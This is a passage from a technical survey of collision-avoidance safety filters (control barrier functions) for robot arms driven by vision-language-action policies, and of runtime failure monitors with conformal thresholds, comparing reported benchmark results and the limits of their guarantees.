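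### Control in discrete steps

Nagumo's theorem requires the condition to hold at every instant, but a computer holds each command until the next update. If the gripper starts at distance $d$ from the margin around the glass and keeps the highest speed permitted there for $T$ seconds, its distance becomes $d(1 - \alpha T)$. With an $\alpha$ of 2 and 100 updates per second, the gripper loses 2% of its distance per step and stays outside the margin. With an $\alpha$ of 5 and a filter that acts only once per 500-millisecond chunk, a gripper that starts 100 millimetres outside the margin could end up 150 millimetres inside it.

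Even a fast filter needs some allowance, because the gradient of $h$ changes as the arm moves. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the condition only at the update times is not sufficient, and adds a margin to the constraint. A larger margin demands stronger commands, so the margin should be as small as the proof permits. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the values of $h$ at successive updates instead of using its derivative. In simplified form, its condition is

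$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\gamma\big(h(x_k)\big) + \delta,$$

where $\gamma$ plays the part of $\alpha$ and the required margin $\delta$ grows in proportion to the update interval.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations and proves that the robot stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding the command is small enough. A developer could use this result by enlarging the keep-out margin to match.

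### Constraints that conflict

Even if each barrier function is valid on its own, there may be no command that satisfies all of their constraints together. Under velocity control with stationary obstacles, a robot inside the safe set can always satisfy them by standing still, which makes every $\dot h$ zero. If the obstacles move, standing still may not satisfy every constraint.

Suppose that a person's hand is 50 millimetres from a gripper on one side, a glass is 20 millimetres away on the other, and $\alpha$ is 2. If the hand approaches at 0.2 metres per second, the gripper has to retreat at 0.1 metres per second or more, but the constraint for the glass allows at most 0.04. Unless the arm can move up or sideways, the program has no solution.

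The usual remedy is a slack variable, which lets the program violate a constraint for a large penalty. The program then always produces a command, but Morton and Pavone say this usually enforces safety without guaranteeing it. The designer can choose in advance which constraint may be violated, for example by allowing slack only for the glass. The proof can then still cover the hand, provided the remaining constraints always have a solution. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) covers combining several barriers when commands are limited.

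Using one Poisson function for the whole scene merges the obstacles, but each sample on the arm still adds a constraint. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues claim that the single function eliminates such conflicts, yet they report that some programs had no solution when $\varepsilon$ was 200 millimetres or more. They also acknowledge that the arm can avoid only obstacles moving below some speed, and that no command can protect its fixed base from an approaching obstacle. Their geometric proof shows that the arm is safe while every sample stays outside the enlarged obstacles. A certifier would need separate evidence that the program always has a solution in the intended workspace.

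The robot can get stuck even when the filter's quadratic program has a solution. If the glass stands directly between the gripper and its goal, the filter may remove all of the commanded motion, leaving none to steer around the glass. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) deals with this problem, in which the filtered robot settles at a point other than its goal. Bahati and colleagues avoided it in one simulation by giving the Poisson function different slopes at different obstacles.

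### Learned barrier functions

A developer who cannot write down a suitable $h$ can train a neural network to represent it. The training loss can penalise sampled states where $h$ has the wrong sign or where no permitted command meets the barrier condition. *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (2025) develops such barriers for arms, defined on the joint angles. A network that meets these requirements at every sampled state may still violate them between samples, so the proof needs a check that covers all states.

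For polynomials, Ames and colleagues describe such a check. A polynomial is never negative if it equals a sum of squares, as $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1$ does, and software can search for a sum of this kind. Let $\rho$ be a polynomial that is negative in forbidden states. If the software finds a polynomial $s$, itself a sum of squares, for which

$$-h(x) - \epsilon + s(x)\rho(x)$$

is a sum of squares for some positive $\epsilon$, then $h$ is negative wherever $\rho$ is. A second test of the same form establishes the barrier condition for a chosen controller. Both the barrier and the equations of motion have to be polynomials, which rules out most neural networks, and Agrawal and Panagou note that the method scales poorly with the number of state variables.

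If $h$ is a neural network, the developer could divide the state space into small boxes and use network verification methods to bound $h$ and its gradient in each. Under velocity control with stationary obstacles, the barrier condition is easy to meet because the arm can stand still. It is harder to prove that $h$ is negative for every pose in which the arm touches something. Dividing the range of each of seven joints into 50 parts gives about $8 \times 10^{11}$ boxes, although a tool could use larger boxes far from obstacles. Torque control doubles the number of state variables and requires proof that the motors can brake the arm in time.

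Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues point out that barriers learned on joint angles have another difficulty because training builds the arm's shape into the network. When the arm holds a mug, the learned barrier needs a new check and a network that already accounts for the combined shape of the arm and mug, whereas a filter based on surface samples needs only extra samples.

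## Barrier filters on vision-language-action policies: theorems and measured collisions

A barrier filter needs the positions of obstacles, which a VLA policy does not supply. Researchers who attach barrier filters to these policies therefore add a second perception system, which turns camera images into simple shapes. The theorems take those shapes as given, so they do not cover a glass that the perception system misses or misplaces. Several groups have counted how often the filtered robots still collide.

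### From image to command

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present AEGIS as the first method to combine control barrier functions with VLA models. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged and works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which answers in text when given an image and a question, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as a red milk carton.
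2. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, draws boxes around possible matches. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence.
3. Two depth cameras give the positions of the points inside the box. The software discards points outside the workspace, then the fifth that lie furthest from the centre, then everything except the largest cluster. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points.
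4. A quadratic program compares this ellipsoid with another one fixed to the gripper, and corrects the policy's command if necessary. It runs 20 times per second and takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. Let $c_g$ and $c_o$ be the centres of the gripper and obstacle ellipsoids, $Q_g$ and $Q_o$ the matrices that describe their shapes, and $n$ a direction of length 1. The gap along $n$ is

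$$h(n) = n^\top(c_o - c_g) - \sqrt{n^\top Q_g\, n} - \sqrt{n^\top Q_o\, n}.$$

The first term is the distance between the centres along $n$, and the square roots are how far each ellipsoid extends in that direction. If $h$ is positive for at least one direction, a plane fits between the ellipsoids, so they do not overlap. The program adjusts $n$ as the gripper moves, because a badly chosen direction would understate the gap and restrict the robot unnecessarily.

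On the kitchen table, the mug is 8 centimetres wide and the glass stands 5 centimetres from it, so the near side of the glass is 9 centimetres from the mug's centre. AEGIS uses a gripper ellipsoid that extends 6 centimetres from its centre in one direction and 12 in another. The smallest ellipsoid around a glass 7 centimetres wide extends about 0.8 centimetres beyond the glass's side. If the gripper's narrow side faces the glass, the gap between the ellipsoids is at least $9 - 6 - 0.8 = 2.2$ centimetres. The ellipsoids can overlap by 3.8 centimetres if the wide side faces the glass, and the filter would then prevent the grasp.

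### The theorem and the benchmark

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the software identifies the hazard correctly, filters the depth points precisely, and fits ellipsoids that completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The gap between the ellipsoids must also be positive at the start. The barrier condition then keeps the gap from becoming negative, so the ellipsoids and the objects inside them stay apart.

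This conditional guarantee covers one gripper and one obstacle, but not the forearm, a second glass or a mug in the gripper. It also depends on the gripper moving exactly as commanded. The third step of the pipeline can violate the enclosure assumption by itself, because it discards the outermost fifth of the points whether or not they are errors, and those points could include a mug's handle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with the obstacle in the robot's path. The resulting 32 scenes have 50 episodes each, for a total of 1,600.

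The VLA policy π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes, whether or not it finished the task. AEGIS raised this to 68.9% when the robot could both move and turn its gripper. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because objects the robot knocks over often block the target. When the robot could move but not turn its gripper, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes.

The remaining 31.1% is about 500 episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors: the software misidentified the obstacle, located it inaccurately, or removed too many depth points. Unprotected links of the arm caused others. They also plot the barrier value during one approach to an obstacle, and it stays positive throughout. But this value measures the gap to the fitted ellipsoid, so it can be positive while the gripper pushes against a part of the object that the ellipsoid leaves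 out.

A corrected command can also lead the policy into unfamiliar states. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle sometimes raised the gripper higher than in almost any training example. At those heights, the policy behaved erratically and did not return to its task. On the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

### Covering more of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, but the elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. The filter also follows a moving hazard by optical flow, which tracks how small patches of an image shift between frames. It moves the centre of the hazard's ellipsoid every fifth control step but keeps the original shape and orientation, and it assumes the hazard stays at the same height.

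The tests used six hazard conditions, with 624 simulated episodes in each. In five conditions, the hazard moved at 50 millimetres per second, circling, shuttling back and forth, or moving away by a set distance and stopping. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision.

| Movement of the hazard | No filter | AEGIS | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.49 | 22.76 | 21.15 |
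| Away by 50 mm | 72.76 | 42.47 | 25.32 |
| Away by 150 mm | 53.04 | 40.22 | 24.52 |
| Away by 300 mm | 45.99 | 29.17 | 22.44 |
| Back and forth over 300 mm | 59.62 | 41.67 | 36.54 |
| Circle of 25 mm radius | 78.85 | 38.14 | 33.65 |
| Average | 65.62 | 35.74 | 27.27 |

The share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The filter performed worst against hazards that never stopped moving.

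A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. A person carried the hazard by hand, so its path varied between episodes. The filter fairly clearly reduced contact, but 16 episodes are too few to estimate the remaining risk precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the contact rate with the filter runs from about 4% to 46%.

Better perception would remove only a small part of the collisions in simulation. Agarwal tested this with the hazard moving 300 millimetres away. The complete system collided in 22.44% of episodes. Replacing optical flow with the hazard's true motion reduced this to 20.19%, and replacing the detected shape with the exact one reduced it to 18.43%. More than four-fifths of the collisions remained even when the filter had the hazard's exact location.

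The experiment does not divide this remainder among its causes, but the design has several weaknesses that exact perception cannot repair:

- The elbow, the upper arm and any object in the gripper have no ellipsoid.
- The filter predicts how the forearm will move from the gripper command, but the low-level controller may choose different joint movements.
- Each command stays in force for 50 milliseconds, while the proof assumes continuous control.
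- The barrier condition leaves out the hazard's velocity.
- When the program has no solution, the robot executes the policy's original command.

The theorem applies to a stationary hazard with exact geometry, continuous control and an optimization problem that always has a solution, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

Average rates can also hide repeated mistakes. The collision rate stayed at 22.44% when the filter used the vision-language model's own description of the hazard instead of a corrected one, but in six of the 624 episodes, the same plausible but wrong phrase made the filter protect the wrong object. An error that recurs whenever a certain object appears could affect one household every day without changing the average.

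Agarwal ran Morton and Pavone's torque-level filter on the same episodes. Its barrier functions had never become negative in Morton and Pavone's own simulation, but here the robot collided in 48.96% of episodes, partly because the filter's spheres do not reach the tips of the open fingers, and a positive barrier protects only the shapes the developer specified. In the 300-millimetre condition, enclosing the hazard in a sphere instead of an ellipsoid cut the collision rate from 31.73% to 25.80%, which did not differ significantly from the multi-link filter's rate.

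Another way to cover the arm is to work with joint angles. *X-Safe* (2026), also known as Any-Body Guard, constructs a polytope, a region with flat faces, around the arm's current joint angles. It then shrinks the policy's actions towards the current position so that they stay inside. The usual alternative, moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one, puts many actions exactly on the boundary, so the policy operates close to collisions. *X-Safe* gives a probabilistic guarantee that the computed regions are unlikely to contain many colliding positions, which is weaker than proving that a region contains none. Agarwal notes that the method treats the scene as almost stationary.

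### What counts as a collision

SafeLIBERO records a collision when the changes in an obstacle's position along the three axes add up to more than one millimetre. For a moving hazard, Agarwal measured displacement from the commanded position, so planned movement did not count. Measuring displacement detects disturbances that a contact check would miss, such as a held object pushing a glass, but it treats a two-millimetre nudge and a toppled glass as the same event.

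Counting only episodes in which the simulator recorded contact between robot and hazard lowers all the collision rates. Across the six conditions, the rate without a filter falls from 65.62% to 53.85%, and the rate with the multi-link filter falls from 27.27% to 13.17%. About four-fifths of the unfiltered collisions involved recorded contact, compared with less than half of the filtered ones. The filter was therefore better at preventing contact than at preventing slight disturbances.

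The remaining collisions also caused smaller disturbances. With stationary hazards, the median displacement in a collision was 147.7 millimetres without a filter and 32.5 millimetres with the five ellipsoids. Either distance would be enough to push a glass off a table if it stood close to the edge. Neither figure measures force, which matters more than displacement when the obstacle is a person's hand.

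### A moving hazard and a static barrier

If the barrier condition leaves out the hazard's velocity, a filter can let the hazard reach the gripper even with perfect knowledge of its position. Let $h$ be the gap and $w$ the speed at which the hazard approaches. The filter allows the gripper to close the gap at a speed of $\alpha h$, as if the hazard were still. If the policy always uses this full allowance, the gap changes according to

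$$\dot h = -\alpha h - w, \qquad h(t) = \left(h_0 + \frac{w}{\alpha}\right)e^{-\alpha t} - \frac{w}{\alpha},$$

where $h_0$ is the gap at the start. As time passes, the first term disappears and the gap settles at $-w/\alpha$.

AEGIS and the multi-link filter both use an $\alpha$ of 10 per second. A hazard that starts 50 millimetres away and approaches at 50 millimetres per second therefore crosses the boundary of the protected region after about a quarter of a second and ends up five millimetres inside. At that depth, the filter makes the gripper retreat at the hazard's speed, so the hazard gets no closer.

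Including $w$ in the constraint removes the error. A developer who knows only a maximum speed can instead enlarge the protected region by $w/\alpha$. An extra margin of five millimetres is acceptable, but Thumm and Althoff assume that a hand can move at up to 2 metres per second. At that speed the margin would be 20 centimetres, the entire distance between the hand and the mug, and the arm would also have to be able to retreat at 2 metres per second.

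Outdated measurements add to the problem, because the multi-link filter updates the hazard's position every 250 milliseconds and the hazard moves 12.5 millimetres in that time. In Agarwal's tests of different update rates, optical flow misplaced the hazard by almost 50 millimetres on average, ten times the error from the missing velocity. Updating at every step did not help much because the tracking was inaccurate.

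A fixed barrier is of little use once the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves into the robot's way for 1.5 seconds and then stops. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, π0.5 collided in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with an ellipsoid fixed at the start, and 27% with the paper's own filter, KNOWS, which updates the positions at every step.

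### Using the policy's attention to find the target

A filter also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. KNOWS does this using the VLA policy's own attention heads, parts of the network that weight some regions of the image more heavily than others when computing an action. Using only four episodes, Park and colleagues selected one head in π0.5 whose weights concentrate on the object the gripper is approaching.

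At each control step, KNOWS adds up the head's recent attention to each object and divides by the object's area in the image. If one object leads by a clear margin, the filter allows contact with it and treats everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, the filter protects every object. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second.

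With stationary obstacles, KNOWS collided in 27% of episodes, compared with 21% for a fixed ellipsoid placed using the simulator's data. Park and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but on the second level of the longest tasks, the collision rates were 39.5% for KNOWS and 14% for the fixed ellipsoid.

A drawback of this method for certification is that the filter depends on the network it is meant to check. If the policy reaches for the glass by mistake, its attention may identify the glass as the target and remove it from the list of obstacles. In 80 episodes, Park and colleagues found that early attention to the correct target predicted success well, so the signal was weaker in the failed episodes, where a filter is often most needed. KNOWS also protects only the gripper, and the paper describes the barrier as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

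### Objects in the gripper

VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues based on Poisson safety functions, puts sample points on a held object as well as on the arm. The developers first place a box around the object and widen it by the farthest the object could shift in the grip. The software then removes parts of the box that the sensors find empty, but keeps the allowance for movement.

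The proof assumes that the object stays fixed to the gripper, that the box contains it, and that the box touches no obstacle at the moment of grasping. A mug standing on a table does not meet the last condition. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the barrier condition to move the object back into the safe set after the grasp. This result is weaker because the robot starts outside the set where the proof guarantees safety.

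*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same gap. Its filter protects the arm before a grasp and the arm plus the object afterwards, and its proof covers each phase separately. A position that is safe for an empty gripper may be unsafe once the mug counts as part of the robot, for example if the mug stands closer to the glass than the required clearance.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. Without samples on the held object, the share fell to 76.7%, close to the 73.0% that AEGIS achieved under the same conditions. Most of VLPSA's advantage over AEGIS on this benchmark therefore came from protecting the held object.

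VLPSA and AEGIS completed similar shares of episodes without a collision, 52.1% and 54.4%. But in the group of tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA reduced overall success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Sometimes the filter pushed the policy off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter was protecting.

Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons for the remaining collisions. The cameras had not seen some of the obstacles, and some objects slipped in the gripper, both of which could happen in any kitchen. In other cases, contact with the simulator's simplified shapes disturbed the arm so much that it no longer followed its commanded velocity.

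VLPSA's guarantee requires the perception system to overestimate obstacles rather than underestimate them. The paper promises a study of sensitivity to this assumption, but the part it refers to describes sensor processing and demonstrations on a real arm, without collision rates for different perception errors. Agarwal did measure how position errors affect collisions for the multi-link filter. Shifting the hazard's ellipsoid by 25 millimetres preserved 92% of the reduction in collisions, and shifting it by 50 millimetres preserved 73%. When the hazard itself moved 50 millimetres while the ellipsoid stayed in place, only 28% of the reduction remained.

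### Why the headline rates cannot be ranked

The researchers tested all these filters with a π0.5 policy on their own versions of SafeLIBERO. The table compares the percentage of episodes with stationary obstacles that had no collisions. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their first two levels.

| Study | What counts as a collision | Source of the obstacle's identity | No filter | AEGIS | New filter |
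|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Displacement over 1 mm | Vision-language model | 17.1 | 68.9 | – |
| Agarwal | Displacement over 1 mm | A different vision-language model | 16.6 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| Park and colleagues | Contact with any non-target obstacle | Policy's attention | 17.7 | 79.2 (imitation with simulator data) | 72.6 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible overlap, or displacement without recorded contact | Simulator's label | 23.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 |

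AEGIS scores from 69% to 79% depending on the study, so a difference of a few points between papers may come from the test. VLPSA received the obstacle's true label, which removes one of the main causes of failure that Hu and colleagues reported. It also ran at 100 commands per second instead of 20. Zhen and colleagues report 97.38% for WBAG on a different test, which monitors every object not involved in the task, but their robot completed its task safely in only 59.38% of episodes.

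A filter's effect also depends on the policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) tests AEGIS on a different VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, trained on collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles near the target, the filter lowered the share of tasks completed without a collision from 39% to 28.5%, whereas it had increased safe completion with π0.5 in the other studies. Evidence for a filter therefore applies to the combination of filter and policy tested, even though the theorem does not depend on the policy.

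### Safety trained into the weights

Developers can instead train the policy itself to avoid collisions. SafeVLA, one such method, gives each action a reward $r_t$ for progress and a cost $c_t$ for unsafe behaviour, then looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Here $d$ is the permitted cost. Both averages are over episodes, so the constraint can hold even when some episodes end in a collision. A barrier condition instead applies to every command.

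*SafeDojo* uses the same idea but trains the policy in a video world model. One network estimates progress from the predicted images, and another estimates the probability of contact for each action. Training increases the penalty for contact when the average cost exceeds the limit and reduces it otherwise. The networks learned from 1,500 simulated episodes for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions.

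With obstacles near the target, the policy trained only on collision-free demonstrations completed 39% of tasks safely, compared with 45% for SafeVLA and 53.25% for SafeDojo. The first policy collided in about 25% of the tasks it completed, and the other two each collided in about 17%. With obstacles in the robot's path, a layout absent from training, SafeVLA and SafeDojo both completed about 50% of tasks safely.

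SafeDojo's average cost in training was 0.101, below its limit of 0.2. That figure averages the 16 highest contact probabilities predicted in each imagined episode. SafeDojo's developers state that meeting the limit in training does not establish that the deployed policy meets the original constraint. Safety learned from demonstrations deteriorates with new layouts and unfamiliar obstacle shapes, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, who cite LIBERO-Safety, another benchmark for VLA models.

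A developer can put a barrier filter on a policy trained this way, and the training may reduce how often the filter has to intervene. The conditional guarantee would still come entirely from the filter and its assumptions.

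## Runtime monitors and what their statistical guarantees cover

A barrier filter works from the positions of obstacles, so it cannot detect that the policy is reaching for the wrong mug or that a mug is slipping out of the gripper. To catch such problems, developers use a runtime monitor, which tracks the policy during execution and raises an alarm when failure looks likely.

Most monitors calculate a failure score at every step and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The score may come from disagreement between successive action chunks, unfamiliar camera images, the policy's internal activations, a vision-language model's estimate of progress, or a prediction of what the next chunk will do. The formal guarantees come from how developers set the threshold, not from the scores themselves.

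### Sentinel

Agia developed Sentinel to detect when a policy fails, either by acting erratically or by making no progress. Sentinel needs no examples of failure. The tests used diffusion policies, which produce action chunks by refining random noise.

The part that detects erratic behaviour, called STAC, uses the overlap between chunks. Suppose the policy outputs 16 actions and the robot executes eight before the next call. The last eight actions of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. When the task is going well, the two plans should roughly agree. Because the policy is random, STAC samples many chunks at each call and compares the two collections. Its score adds up the differences since the start of the run:

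$$C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} D(P_{i-1}, Q_i).$$

$P_{i-1}$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of actions planned in calls $i-1$ and $i$, respectively, for the moments both calls cover. The statistical distance $D$ is zero when the two distributions match. The alarm threshold is a single number taken from the scores of successful runs.

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by repeatedly closing the gripper beside the mug. Successive chunks then agree, so STAC raises no alarm. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing.

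Agia tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks (pushing a T-shaped block, covering an object and closing a box) and on a real robot that tucked in a chair. The failures in the block task came from blocks of other shapes and sizes, and those in the chair task came from chairs that started in other positions.

Other groups have tested STAC without the vision-language model. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, ran it on a simulated arm that had to place a square nut on a peg. STAC took an average of 352 steps to detect a failure, although a successful run took only 151. Sampling 256 chunks took 1.45 seconds per step. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, suggest that the alarms come late because failed runs last longer, so a cumulative score eventually exceeds the threshold for that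 reason alone.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions

FAIL-Detect, the monitor that Xu and colleagues propose, also learns only from successes. Its most consistent score comes from a network $f$ trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. For a new observation $o$, the score is

$$\lVert o + f(o) \rVert^2.$$

Familiar observations end up close to typical noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to end up far from zero and get a high score. Computing the score took 0.04 seconds per step on the peg task.

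Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but these averages are based on the best of several scores in each case. A developer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do worse.

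A policy may still succeed when an image is unfamiliar, for example when the table has a new tablecloth. FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, therefore raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It measures uncertainty by sampling several action chunks and estimating their entropy, which is low when the samples form a few tight clusters. The entropy therefore stays low if half the samples pass the glass on the left and half on the right. STAC can react in this case because the action distribution changes when the arm commits to one side.

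FIPER also adds up its scores over a short recent window instead of the whole run. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 68% for STAC. On average, it detected failures 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and the type of threshold based on results from these same tasks, so the figures may overstate its performance.

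### A threshold that changes during the run

Scores vary during a normal run. They may be low while the arm crosses open space and higher when the gripper closes on the mug. A constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp could miss an earlier problem, so most recent monitors vary the threshold over time.

Xu and colleagues split the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step and a width $w_t$, which can be larger where scores vary more. For each run $j$ in the second group, with score $s_t^{(j)}$ at step $t$, they find the largest deviation from the average. For an upper threshold, this is

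$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$

The conformal rule then picks a value $h$ from these deviations, and the threshold becomes

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t.$$

Suppose the average score is 0.2 with a width of 0.05 after three seconds, and 0.5 with a width of 0.1 after six. A successful run that scores 0.3 and 0.65 at these times deviates by 2 and 1.5 widths. If the run never deviates by more than 2 widths, its $D_j$ is 2. With 39 runs in the second group and a target of 5% false alarms, $h$ is the 38th smallest deviation. If $h$ is 2.4, the alarm threshold is 0.32 after three seconds and 0.74 after six.

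Each run contributes only its largest deviation, so the 5% applies to the entire run and does not add up over time steps.

### What the band guarantees

Let $\alpha$ be the target rate. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the band guarantees that

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{the run succeeds}) \le \alpha.$$

The guarantee bounds the chance of a false alarm on a new successful run, but not the chance that a failed run passes without an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm would therefore meet it. Römer and colleagues state that their result concerns recognising successes, not failures.

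The guarantee also does not give the probability that an alarm is correct. *SAFE* (2025), which proposes another monitor, says that when a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$. This wording is easy to misread as giving that probability. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail, the monitor detects 72% of failures, and 5% of successful runs set off a false alarm. The monitor then raises about 14 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms are false.

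Römer and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the type of threshold. FIPER detected 72% of failures with the band and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. With a simpler threshold, set separately at each time step, it detected 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. The target false alarm rate for both was between 1% and 10%. The theorem does not cover the simpler threshold, because a run has a new chance of exceeding it at every step. The band also missed its target, but the tests included scenes unlike those used for calibration.

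Like any conformal guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets. In the towel test, 23 successful runs determined the width of the band, so a 5% target required $h$ to be the largest of the 23 deviations. If the scores vary continuously, about 31% of such calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 9% give a rate above 10%. Xu and colleagues had 629 runs for one policy on the simulated peg task, enough that the true rate would almost always be between 3% and 7%.

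Some published calibration sets are too small for their targets. Römer and colleagues used ten successful runs for each real task and set targets as low as 1%, but with ten runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a bound below 1/11, or about 9%. They also trained the detector of unfamiliar observations on the same runs, and they acknowledge that the proof does not strictly allow this.

### Bounding missed failures

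A bound on missed failures needs failed runs for calibration. Mootz and colleagues' calibration of latent safety filters uses unsafe actions in this way to bound misses at a single step, and a developer could apply the same idea to whole runs. The developer records $K$ failures and calculates the largest deviation in each, as above. To miss at most a fraction $\beta$ of new failures, the developer sorts these deviations from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

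$$k = \lfloor (K+1)\beta \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score reaches that level. A new failure escapes only if its largest deviation is below the $k$-th smallest, which has a probability of at most $k/(K+1)$. A target of one in a thousand needs at least 999 failures.

The bound holds only if new failures are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so recordings of dropped mugs give no bound for toppled glasses. Römer and colleagues avoid failure data because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each.

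The developer may also be unable to meet both targets. The limit on false alarms sets a minimum for $h$, and the limit on missed failures sets a maximum. If the scores of successful and failed runs overlap too much, the minimum is higher than the maximum. In a safety case, the developer would normally give priority to limiting missed failures and accept more interruptions from false alarms.

The monitors discussed here have no bound on missed failures. Several learn from failures, but their developers set the thresholds using only successful runs.

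### Monitors trained on failures

*SAFE* reads the activations of a VLA policy's last layer, the list of numbers $e_t$ from which the policy computes its actions. In one version, a small network $g$ converts them into a value at each step, and the score is the running total

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $\sigma$ keeps each value between 0 and 1. Training uses successful and failed runs from several tasks and raises the scores of the failed ones. On tasks left out of training, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator.

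SAFE's training needs only one label per run, success or failure. A run in which the robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl therefore counts as a failure from the first step. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, reduce this problem by comparing only the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one. For each such pair, training minimises

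$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big),$$

which is zero once the failed run's peak is higher by at least the margin $m$. A further term encourages scores to stay high after the sharpest rise. With the policy OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 83% on tasks left out of training, compared with 78% for SAFE. On a real arm, it reached 91% and 97% on new tasks in two groups.

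These accuracies are averages over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. At the 20% target, a robot that would otherwise complete 100 tasks a day without trouble could stop unnecessarily about 20 times a day.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk before the robot acts. It first trains a detector that rates the risk in the current camera images. It then trains a predictor that takes the current image features and the proposed action chunk, and predicts the image features after the robot executes the chunk. The same detector rates the risk in these predicted features. Replacing the chunk with one from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%, so the score depends on the proposed action.

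An alarm from either the detector or the predictor triggers ReAP, so if each has a false-alarm bound of 5%, the combined false-alarm rate is guaranteed only to be at most 10%. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds, so the combined alarm keeps the bound that each score has alone.

Liu and colleagues also ran older monitors on LIBERO-10. The table gives balanced accuracy and the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a percentage of the run's length. Missed failures count as 100%.

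| Monitor | Accuracy with OpenVLA | First alarm with OpenVLA | Accuracy with π0 | First alarm with π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | – | 57.8 | 23.5 |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 53.1 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 45.4 |
| FIPER | 80.8 | 81.2 | 86.6 | 51.8 |
| SAFE | 68.7 | 64.1 | 86.9 | 37.8 |
| ReAP | 77.0 | 32.6 | 86.5 | 39.5 |

With OpenVLA, FIPER was the most accurate monitor but raised its alarms late, while ReAP was slightly less accurate but raised them much earlier. With π0, the accuracies of four monitors were within a percentage point of each other. STAC's early alarms are of little value because it was only slightly better than guessing. On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes.

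### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

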